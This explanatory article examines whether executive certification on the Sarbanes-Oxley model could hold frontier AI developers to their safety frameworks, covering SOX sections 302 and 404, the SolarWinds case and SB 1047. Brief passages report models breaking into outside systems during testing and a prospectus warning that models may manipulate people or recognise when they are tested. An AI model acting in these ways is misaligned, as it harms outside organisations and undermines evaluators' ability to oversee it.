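# Executive certification of AI safety compliance on the Sarbanes-Oxley model

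## What an executive certification is and why it was proposed for AI

An officer certification is a signed statement by a named senior officer that specified facts about a company are true, or that the company met specified duties. The officer signs personally and faces a consequence, such as a fine or a prison term, if the statement is false. The best-known example comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US financial law that requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to certify its quarterly and annual reports and vouch for the internal controls behind them. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its people follow its rules and its reports are accurate.

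Legislators have since tried to apply executive certification to artificial intelligence. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer of an AI developer to sign a yearly statement about compliance with the bill's safety duties. In November 2026 New York lawmakers were proposing a second version of their state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The new bill would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Such laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of them set the threshold by computing power. New York's existing act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

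### Four documents that are easy to confuse

An executive certification is signed by an officer of the company, whereas an auditor's attestation is an opinion signed by an independent firm that has examined the company's controls or compliance. American financial law uses both, and the reform plan that President George W. Bush announced in March 2002 gave a separate reason for each. According to the plan's text, reprinted by Deloitte as *President Bush's "Ten-Point Plan"*, the chief executive owes shareholders an account of the firm because he oversees all of it, full time. The plan describes the auditor as an external check on management, though one that "cannot prevent intentional deceit". An officer may know the truth and have reasons to hide it, while an auditor has fewer such reasons but depends on what the company lets him see.

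In AI, outside checks on compliance have received more attention than internal ones. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out how an independent party could assess whether a developer follows its own safety rules. It uses the term "review" because audits tend to follow a more formal procedure and provide more assurance. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent compliance audits from the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would go further and have the state license the auditors (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). A legislature can require outside audits without requiring an officer to certify compliance, or require certification without audits.

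To get a certificate, an aircraft design must meet a safety standard set by the regulator, not the manufacturer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the American standard as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By contrast, an officer who certifies compliance is vouching for the company's conduct, not for the safety of its models. The certification can be true even if a model is dangerous, because the company may have followed every rule that applied to it and still released a dangerous model.

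Companies also publish statements in their own name that no individual signs. Frontier developers produce many of these, including the system card, which accompanies each new model and lists its limits and failures. If a passage in a system card is wrong, the company may have to answer for it, but no individual has personally vouched for that passage.

A public statement needs more than a signature to be a certification. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. The accord is also a promise about what the companies will do, whereas a certification is a statement about what a company has done. Breaking the promise later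 would not necessarily mean that the signatories lied when they made it, but a false certification is already false when the officer signs it.

The accord is otherwise close to the financial model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The four layers do not include an officer who states at the end of the year that the other arrangements worked.

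### Enron, WorldCom and the executives who did not know

The 2002 Act followed two accounting scandals, which Solman explained in an August 2002 television report, *Background: Vouching for Veracity*. The energy company Enron moved debts onto partnerships that it effectively owned, some of them managed by its own chief financial officer, so that its balance sheet showed fewer liabilities than the company had. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, paid rent for lines it never used and booked the rent as a long-term investment instead of an expense for that year, which made its profits look larger. Two former chief executives of Enron, Jeffrey Skilling and Kenneth Lay, said they had not known the numbers.

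That defence is hard to rebut in a large company, because liability for fraud usually depends on what the accused person knew, and several layers of managers stand between a chief executive and the ledger. A main purpose of the signature was to remove that defence. The third point of Bush's plan was that chief executives should "personally vouch for the veracity, timeliness, and fairness" of their companies' disclosures (White House 2002). Until then, according to the plan, they had typically signed only a "bare-bones certification" of the annual accounts.

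The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the reports of public companies, proposed a rule to this effect that June in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies’ Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). The chief executive and the chief financial officer would each certify that they had read the report, that to their knowledge it was true in all important respects, and that it contained everything they knew of and believed was important to a reasonable investor. Nobody would be allowed to sign for them under a power of attorney.

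An officer can still defend himself by saying that he read the report and honestly believed it, because he certifies it only to the best of his knowledge. He can't say that he never read it without admitting that his certification was false. The draft also required companies to maintain procedures for collecting the information they had to disclose, and to have those procedures evaluated regularly, with the officers reviewing the results. This makes it harder for an officer to claim that nobody told him. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a law firm's guide to the final rules, says the goal is to prevent signers from claiming afterwards that they didn't know what was going on at the company.

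Congress was acting at the same time. The House of Representatives had passed a corporate responsibility bill by 24 April 2002, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. Section 302 of the Act gave the SEC until 29 August to adopt certification rules, according to the SEC's August 2002 supplement to its own draft. Section 906 added a further certification with criminal penalties, which the SEC's draft did not have. In the meantime, the SEC had ordered the largest companies, 942 by Solman's count, to submit sworn-style statements about their existing reports, with most due by mid-August.

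The idea of having executives sign company reports is older than the scandals, and its history is a reason for some caution. In 1977 an advisory committee suggested that senior executives review their companies' reports. In 1980 the SEC required the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the controller and a majority of the board to sign the annual report, because it expected people to pay more attention to what they had to sign. In 1998 it proposed that signers also certify that they had read the document and knew of no material untruth in it. More commenters opposed that than supported it, many of them worried about paperwork and liability. In June 2002, after 22 years of signed annual reports, the SEC wrote that questions had arisen about whether senior officials gave their reports "sufficient attention". This history counts against the idea that signing is enough by itself. It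 doesn't show that signatures are useless, because nobody knows how careless the officers would have been without them, and the 2002 version made signers state specific things about what they had read and what they knew.

### Safety frameworks, and who can see whether a developer follows one

In AI, the rough counterpart of a company's accounts is the developer's safety framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. SB 1047 called its version a safety and security protocol. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are prominent examples. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, such as large cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control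 over an AI system. Many of their rules are conditional. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place or hold the model back.

Publishing a framework began as a voluntary practice but is becoming a legal duty. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. New York's act lists subjects the framework must address, including risk assessment, deployment decisions, the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and incident response.

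Outsiders can read a company's published safety rules but can't see whether staff follow them. Suppose a framework says that staff will test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and that the company will hold back any model above a certain score. Only someone inside the company, and probably on the right team, could find out whether staff tested the final version of the model or an earlier one, how hard they tried, and what happened to an awkward result. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes that the companies have built real procedures but "nobody independent checks that the process happened" (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, an opinion piece). He proposes outside standards and outside auditors, and does not list an officer's signature among the essentials.

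In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and some of the affected organizations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. When the victim doesn't notice a break-in, the public depends on the developer to disclose it. New York has set up a research centre to check the companies' work, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly.

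Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a framework and nearly everybody else, including customers, governments, and the company's own senior management and board. The officer who signs the certification is therefore likely to start out not knowing whether the statement is true. Since a signature can't pass on knowledge the signer doesn't have, requiring one is useful only if it makes the officer find out.

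Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance, which is whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy, which is whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low. Certifying compliance does not establish adequacy, because a company with lax rules could truthfully certify that it had followed them. The gap is narrower in accounting, where an outside standards board writes the rules, than in frontier AI, where each developer largely writes its own framework. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had explicitly stated how much risk it was willing to accept, for instance as a maximum yearly chance that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

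Executive certification was probably proposed for AI because regulators depend on the companies' knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that relies on developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they can. An officer certification fits easily into such an arrangement because it leaves the expertise with the companies and makes one identifiable person answerable for what each company reports about itself.

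### What supporters expect a signature to do

Supporters of officer certification expect three effects, all of which the SEC predicted in its June 2002 draft. For AI developers, these effects are still predictions.

The SEC believed that certification would cause officers to review their reports more carefully and take a larger part in preparing them. If so, officers should ask more questions before signing, and companies should catch more errors before they publish. There is at least one alleged counterexample from the early years, though a single case is weak evidence about officers in general. In its complaint against Cedric Kushner Promotions, the SEC claimed that the chief executive had signed both the annual report and the certification without reading either. The commentary *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004) reports a securities lawyer's view that the conduct was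 bad enough for the SEC to have sued anyway.

Certification is also meant to move information up the company. The SEC wanted internal procedures that would carry important facts to the people who decide on disclosure, and an officer who must personally sign has a motive to insist on them. In practice, many signing officers ask for sub-certifications, which are signed statements from managers below them. These may reveal real problems, or they may produce paperwork that everyone relies on and nobody has checked. FindLaw's guide warns of the second outcome, in which responsibility falls on someone else or no one knows who is responsible. Research cited by Homewood and colleagues also found that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about compliance problems they had kept from upper management. If that is common at AI developers, an auditor's visit may bring out more bad news than an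 officer's signature does.

Finally, a signature is supposed to let people assign blame afterwards. The SEC wanted only to "reinforce" officers' accountability, because it thought they were already liable for the reports they signed, and it saw no unacceptable increase in their risk. Congress added criminal penalties, so it evidently wanted officers to have more to fear. The test is whether certification lets regulators and prosecutors reach individuals they could not have reached before, or only adds one more charge to cases they would have won anyway.

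These effects may not support one another. If punishment depends on what the signer knew, an officer who fears it has a reason to investigate but also a reason to avoid learning certain facts. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether the law also punishes him for failing to ask.

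## How the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications work

Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley contains the officers' certification. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's financial controls each year and, at larger companies, an auditor to attest to them. Officer certification for AI resembles section 302 more closely because both require a personal signature. But the officers who sign each quarter rely heavily on the testing their companies do for section 404, so a legislature that copied the signature without the testing would probably end up with a weaker safeguard than the original.

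### What the two officers certify

Section 302, as codified, leaves the certification rule to the SEC, which has set exact wording that officers may not soften.

Under the wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, the officer certifies that he has reviewed the report and that, to his knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The SEC's June 2002 draft had a similar certification. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The SEC's final rule of August 2002 covers the "financial and other information" in a report, so the officer vouches for the accounts and for what the company writes about its products, lawsuits and risks.

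In a separate clause, the officer certifies, again to his knowledge, that the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results. The SEC deliberately did not tie this to accounting standards. A company can follow every accounting rule and still give a false picture, and an officer who knows the picture is false can't defend himself by saying the company followed the rules.

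Both officers accept responsibility for establishing and maintaining internal controls. They certify that they designed the controls, or had others design them under their supervision, so that important information reaches the officers from the rest of the company. They also certify that they have evaluated how well the controls work and that the report gives their conclusions.

The duty to evaluate controls has no qualifier about the officer's knowledge, which partly solves the problem of the officer who would rather not find out. An officer who never looked can honestly say that he knows of no error in the report, but not that he evaluated the controls.

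The officers must also have told the auditors and the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts, about any serious flaws in the controls. They must have reported any fraud, however small, by managers or by other employees with a significant role in the controls. If the clerk who approves payments has faked a $500 expense claim, the amount is too small to matter to investors, but the auditors need to know that they can't trust that clerk's approvals. The company doesn't have to publish these disclosures unless something else requires it to.

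Finally, the report must disclose to investors significant changes in the company's financial controls. In the SEC's current version, these are changes during the latest quarter that have materially affected the controls or are reasonably likely to.

Congress referred only to "internal controls" in section 302, and the SEC split these into two kinds. Internal control over financial reporting, the narrower kind, consists of the procedures that make the financial statements reliable, such as reconciling bank accounts or requiring two people to approve a payment. Disclosure controls, the information-gathering procedures that the June draft had called for, cover anything the company must report, financial or not. If a company faces a large lawsuit, its disclosure controls should get the news from the legal department to the people drafting the quarterly report. The distinction matters for AI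 because a safety failure has little to do with bookkeeping but may well be something investors should hear about.

### The yearly assessment and the auditor

Under section 404(a), management must state each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the financial year. The SEC rule *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) put this requirement into practice. Section 404(b) adds the auditor's attestation on the same controls.

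The SEC first proposed that companies fully evaluate their financial controls every quarter, and many commenters objected. Under the final rules, as FindLaw summarises them, companies report on these controls once a year and disclose material changes quarterly. For financial controls, three of an officer's four certifications each year therefore rely on the last annual assessment and a check for any changes since. Officers still evaluate disclosure controls every quarter.

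Smaller companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation but not from the officers' certification. The exemption depends on public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. Companies with a float of $700 million or more are "large accelerated filers", and those between $75 million and $700 million are "accelerated filers", according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. Both groups generally need the attestation. Companies below $75 million don't, and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. "Emerging growth companies" are also exempt for up to five years after listing. Their yearly revenue must be under $1.235 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. A newly listed company of any size can omit both the management assessment and the attestation until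 its second annual report.

The SEC requires management to judge whether controls are "effective" against a recognised framework from a body that consulted the public in drafting it. Nearly all American companies use the one from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five accounting and finance associations set up in the 1980s. COSO published its framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework has five components: the control environment (roughly, whether the people at the top take controls seriously), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. These components are divided into 17 principles, such as holding people accountable for their control duties. A company matches its controls, often several hundred, to the principles and looks for gaps.

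Without a shared framework, each company's management could decide for itself what "effective" meant, and an auditor would have no firm basis for disagreeing. The COSO framework addresses whether the company has a dependable process for getting its accounts right, while accounting standards determine whether the accounts are right.

The COSO framework is also designed to cover a company's operations and its compliance with laws, as well as its reporting. Management could use it to assess whether staff follow an AI safety framework, but section 404 requires only the part on financial reporting.

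### One quarter at a large company

Suppose a large listed company rents computing capacity from several suppliers, and its third quarter ends on 30 September. One of its accounting managers is a control owner, responsible for carrying out a particular control. Each month she compares the suppliers' invoices with the usage the company's engineers recorded and investigates any gap above a set amount. The quarterly report is due on 9 November, 40 days after the quarter ends.

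In early October she makes the September comparison, saves the evidence and confirms in writing that she has done it. During the year, someone who doesn't work for her, usually in internal audit or a dedicated controls team, repeats a sample of these checks to see whether they are reliable.

Her division's finance chief then signs a sub-certification. It might state that he has reviewed the division's figures and knows of no material error in them, that the division's controls operated during the quarter, and that he has listed every exception he knows of. Other divisions do the same, and many companies collect similar statements from the heads of legal, human resources and information security. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules requires any of this. Companies use sub-certifications because the two certifying officers cannot personally check a business with tens of thousands of employees.

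In late October the papers reach the disclosure committee. The SEC recommended in 2002 that companies form one, and suggested members such as the controller, the senior lawyer responsible for disclosure, the head of risk management and the head of investor relations. The committee compares the draft report with the sub-certifications and considers whether any exceptions in them are important enough to disclose. Its chair then briefs the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Meanwhile the outside auditor reviews the quarterly figures, with much less testing than in the annual audit, and discusses them with the audit committee. A day or so before the deadline the two officers sign their certifications, which the company files with the report.

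The chief executive has seen none of the invoices. He relies on a briefing based on a committee's reading of a division chief's statement, which is itself based on what a manager who did see them reported. A sub-certification with no exceptions looks the same whether the division chief searched hard and found nothing or signed it with little checking, and the independent testing helps the people above him tell the difference. Sub-certifications also give the signing officer evidence he can use if he later has to show that he acted in good faith, so he has a reason to collect them even if he learns little from them.

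### Grading a flaw in the controls

Suppose the testers find that the manager never made the August comparison. They look at the invoices and discover that a supplier overcharged the company by $4 million. Management now has to give the flaw one of three grades.

| Grade | Test | What the signing officers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control would not catch errors in the accounts in good time | Nothing in the certification; staff record the flaw and fix it |
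| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Tell the auditors and the audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would go uncaught | Tell the auditors and the audit committee, disclose the weakness publicly, and conclude that the financial controls are not effective |

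The grade depends on how large an error could have gone undetected, and the $4 million mistake is only a clue to that. Suppose $6 billion of invoices pass through this comparison each quarter, and an error of $300 million would be material for a company of this size. If no other control would reliably have caught an error that large, the company probably has a material weakness, even though the only known mistake is trivial. If the finance department also reviews spending against budget, and that review would have caught any error above $100 million, the flaw is more likely a significant deficiency.

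Much therefore depends on a judgement about errors that never happened. Management makes that judgement first and has an obvious interest in the lower grade, because the company must disclose a material weakness to investors but need not disclose a significant deficiency. A single material weakness prevents management from calling its financial controls effective, and an auditor who agrees that there is one must give an adverse opinion. Management's interest in the lower grade is a large part of the case for section 404(b), because the auditor can insist on the higher one.

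The annual assessment describes the controls as they stood on the last day of the financial year. A company whose year ends in December can therefore find a weakness in October, repair it, test the repair and truthfully report that its controls were effective at year-end.

An officer can sign a section 302 certification while his company has a material weakness. He certifies that he evaluated the controls and reported his conclusions, which may include that the controls failed. If the certification instead stated that the company had complied with all its duties, an officer who found a breach could not sign it truthfully.

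### Which AI developers are already covered

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been public companies for years, and their officers certify every report. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic, valued at about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is the large exception, and as of December 2026 its officers have no public reports to certify. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

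Anthropic's officers have probably not signed a section 302 certification yet either. The section applies to quarterly and annual reports, but a company sells its first shares through a registration statement, which has separate liability rules. Anthropic's registration statement already included its third-quarter results, so its first certified report should be the annual report for 2026, due at the end of March 2027. Because the company is newly listed, that report can omit the assessment of financial controls, and the officers' certification can omit the design of those controls.

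Anthropic's executives will have plenty to certify in its accounts. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, and that a non-cash charge on convertible notes accounts for most of its $104 billion net loss over nine months. Seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a special share, while a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Nasdaq exempts companies under such control from some of its rules on independent directors but still requires an independent audit committee, so the executives will have someone outside management to tell about flaws and fraud.

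A pending SEC rule change will affect when an auditor must first attest to Anthropic's financial controls. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a non-accelerated filer, a class made up mostly of small companies, because a company must file reports for 12 months before it can enter a higher class. Under current rules, Anthropic should become a large accelerated filer by the end of 2027 and would need an attestation for that year. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* explains that in May 2026 the SEC proposed lengthening the wait from 12 months to 60 and raising the float threshold from $700 million to $2 billion. Anthropic and SpaceX could then go without an attestation until their annual reports for 2031. Anthropic's revenue is far too high for it to qualify as an emerging growth company, but the proposal would in effect give it the same five years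 without an attestation. Cooley's *SEC proposes simplified filer status rules and expanded disclosure accommodations* (2026) describes this as a minimum five-year on-ramp for every new public company "regardless of public float".

The SEC justifies the change by arguing that reporting costs keep companies off the stock market. The number of domestic companies filing reports fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024, and the agency thinks lighter rules would bring some back. It estimates that the change would exempt about 81% of reporting companies from the attestation, but that these companies account for only about 6.5% of total public float. The argument is fair for small companies but poor for SpaceX and Anthropic, which both listed after the SEC made its estimate.

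In a comment letter, the law professor George Georgiev supported simpler categories but opposed the proposal in its current form. Georgiev (2026) doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority to exempt most public companies from so much of the regime Congress designed for them. The SEC could adopt the proposal as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*. The proposal would not change the officers' certification, and Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that every public company would still have to make the management assessment.

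A second SEC proposal from May 2026 would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The six-month form would require the same officer certifications, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime For Public Companies* (2026). A company that chose it would file two certified reports a year instead of four, so its officers would have half as many occasions to ask questions before signing.

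### How far the certifications reach into AI safety

The clause on misstatements already covers whatever a listed developer writes about safety in its reports. About 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's draft prospectus discuss risks, including the chance that the company's models manipulate people or behave harmfully. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, in International Business Times, reports that the prospectus also warned that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the company can learn about their safety. If similar passages appear in the annual report, the chief executive and chief financial officer will certify them along with the accounts.

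Suppose a company states in its annual report that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but the chief executive knows that staff skipped the tests for one model. If a reasonable investor would care, his certification is false. If the report doesn't mention testing, he could probably sign truthfully, unless the lapse was serious enough that investors needed to know about it anyway. The SEC's forms don't require a developer to say whether it followed its safety framework, and leaving something out breaches this clause only if it makes the rest of the report misleading.

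Investors also care about different things from the public. A release that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe might leave the company's expected profits unchanged or increase them.

Companies write mostly about what "could" go wrong, and such statements are hard to prove false. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company's filing plays down the danger a good deal. Even if he is right, a choice of emphasis is rarely an untrue statement of fact. But this protection has limits once the risk has come true. In 2018 Alphabet found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data, but it told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer could face a similar claim if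 it warned that its models might one day break into outside systems when it knew that they already had.

The proposal on filer status would also let exempt companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports entirely, Georgiev points out. Anthropic would be exempt until 2031, so its officers might have far less text about safety to certify. The company would probably keep some warnings anyway, because careful warnings help protect it against lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong.

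Disclosure controls could apply more broadly, since they cover the collection of information as well as the finished report. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had no procedures for gathering employees' complaints of workplace misconduct and judging whether investors needed to hear about them. By the same reasoning, a listed AI developer would need a way to get safety researchers' complaints to its disclosure committee. But Activision settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the theory, and one SEC commissioner dissented.

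A 2023 SEC rule also requires listed companies to promptly disclose material cybersecurity incidents. The rule covers harm to the company's own systems and data. A developer whose model broke into somebody else's network, as happened during testing in the summer of 2026, might have nothing to report under it, although the lawsuits that followed could be material.

The clearest limit comes from the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-monitoring software. In 2020 it emerged that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates that went to as many as 18,000 customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Among other things, it alleged that Brown had signed sub-certifications about SolarWinds' security controls and that senior executives had relied on them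 for the company's public reports.

One of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds rested on a 1977 law that requires listed companies to keep "internal accounting controls", including controls that allow access to company assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that SolarWinds's source code was one of its most important assets, so poor passwords and loose access rights were failures of accounting control. Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal district court in Manhattan, rejected this argument in July 2024. He read the law as covering controls over a company's financial accounting, and warned that the SEC's reading would let it regulate the padlocks on storage sheds and the safety measures at water parks.

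The ruling interpreted the 1977 law, not section 302 or 404. But the SEC's definition of internal control over financial reporting is tied to the financial statements at least as closely as the 1977 law is, so the court's reasoning probably applies to those sections too. If the passwords protecting a software company's main product are not accounting controls, tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon almost certainly aren't either.

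The SEC also claimed that SolarWinds had poor disclosure controls. The company had a procedure for scoring security incidents and passing the serious ones to top executives. In 2020 staff scored two attacks involving customers too low, so the executives who decided on disclosure did not get reports they should have had. Engelmayer dismissed this claim too, because the company had a reasonable system and mistakes in applying it did not prove the system was deficient. On this view, an AI developer with a sensible escalation procedure could lose track of an alarming test result through one employee's misjudgement without breaking the rules on disclosure controls.

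Judge Engelmayer did let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website, which no officer had certified. The statement described strict password and access rules, and the SEC alleged that the company and Brown knew staff were not following them. A listed developer's published safety framework is a similar document, and a knowingly false claim in it could be securities fraud even without a certification, if the claim mattered to investors. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before trial, so no appeals court has reviewed Engelmayer's reading of accounting controls. Another judge could disagree with it, but the SEC seems unlikely to try the same argument on an AI developer after abandoning this case.

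## The officer's statement in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made an officer vouch directly for a developer's safety work, which Section 302 covers only through what the company tells investors. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the heading of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August. The first and last versions both required an officer's signature, but the consequences of signing a false statement changed a great deal.

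### From a certification to a statement

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have set up a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Each year, developers of the largest models would send the division a certification, signed by the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer", that they had met the bill's safety duties. The division would review the certifications and publish a summary of its findings.

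At this stage, the penalty of perjury applied to a document certifying a "positive safety determination", not to this yearly certification. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could rule it out made a positive safety determination and was exempt from most of the safety duties, but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule it out had to meet those duties and submit the yearly certification. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version, describes the same arrangement and mentions perjury only for the safety determination.

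By the California Legislature's print of 16 April, the penalty of perjury also covered the yearly certification and a further certification due soon after a model's commercial release. The safety determination was now called a "limited duty exemption", and developers could choose whether to claim it. All three perjury clauses remained in the Legislature's print of 5 June.

The exemption disappeared later that month. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could not test a model it had not yet trained, and so could not know whether the model qualified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, quotes this objection and proposes abolishing the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would then have the same duties, and would certify compliance each year for as long as the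 model stayed in commercial or public use. The committee also added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model.

The largest change to the officer's duty came in August, when amendments removed the penalty of perjury, renamed the certification a "statement of compliance", dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and sent the statement to the Attorney General instead. Calvin lists these amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, a committee approved the amended bill 11 to 3 on 15 August, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 August.

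The end of the division affected the officers' signed statements. Calvin names three duties that passed from the division to an existing state agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Reading the statements is not among them. They would have gone to the Attorney General, a busy law enforcement office, with no instruction to review them or report on them.

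After a last round of amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. The account of the final duty below follows the enrolled bill, the official copy the California Legislature sent to the governor.

### The dispute over prison

In the summer of 2024, the startup investor Y Combinator and other opponents warned that AI developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. In an open letter that July to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener replied that the bill put people at risk of prosecution only for deliberately lying to the state, not for an honest mistake about a model.

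The opponents' worry had some basis, because the official digest printed with the bill stated from the start that the bill would expand the crime of perjury, which California punishes with up to four years in prison. The word "developer" probably made the worry worse. In the bill it meant the company that trained the model, but in ordinary speech it means a programmer, and programmers would not have signed these certifications.

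Wiener was right on the main point. Perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state as true a material matter that he knows is false, and someone who fails to predict a misuse has not made a false statement. The June text also defined "reasonable assurance" as something short of certainty. It excused a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

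California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement he knows to be false. An officer who certified full compliance without checking could therefore have faced some risk of perjury liability, although an honest belief in what he signed would have been a defence. A chief technology officer might reasonably have disliked this, but it is also the best argument for the clause. It would have put at risk officers who preferred not to find out whether their company complied, whom the ordinary rules on fraud tend not to hold liable.

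The August amendments ended the dispute by removing the clause. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended text, says that the only criminal penalty had been for "intentionally lying on a business statement" and that it was now gone. Wiener had the stronger argument about what the clause meant, but he agreed to drop the clause. He presented the amendments as a response to "core concerns from industry leaders", in remarks quoted by THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

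### What the officer would have signed

Under section 22603(f) of the enrolled bill, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign a yearly statement of compliance with "the requirements of this section". That section required the developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The developer also had to make sure staff followed the protocol as written. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

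The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar severity.

Under SB 1047, the officer would have vouched to some extent for the quality of the developer's safety protocol, as well as for compliance with it. The bill required the protocol to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care if staff carried them out, and its ban on unreasonable risk applied whatever the protocol said.

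This made the statement more valuable but also harder to prove false. Whether a company took reasonable care is a legal judgement on which informed people can differ, unlike the factual question of whether staff ran a test, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that an officer knew the company's care was unreasonable. The bill gave the officer little help either. The statement had no qualifier such as "to my knowledge", and the bill provided no wording for a company that had complied with everything except one item. The officer could presumably have listed the exception, because the bill set only the minimum contents, but it would be odd for a statement of compliance to admit a breach.

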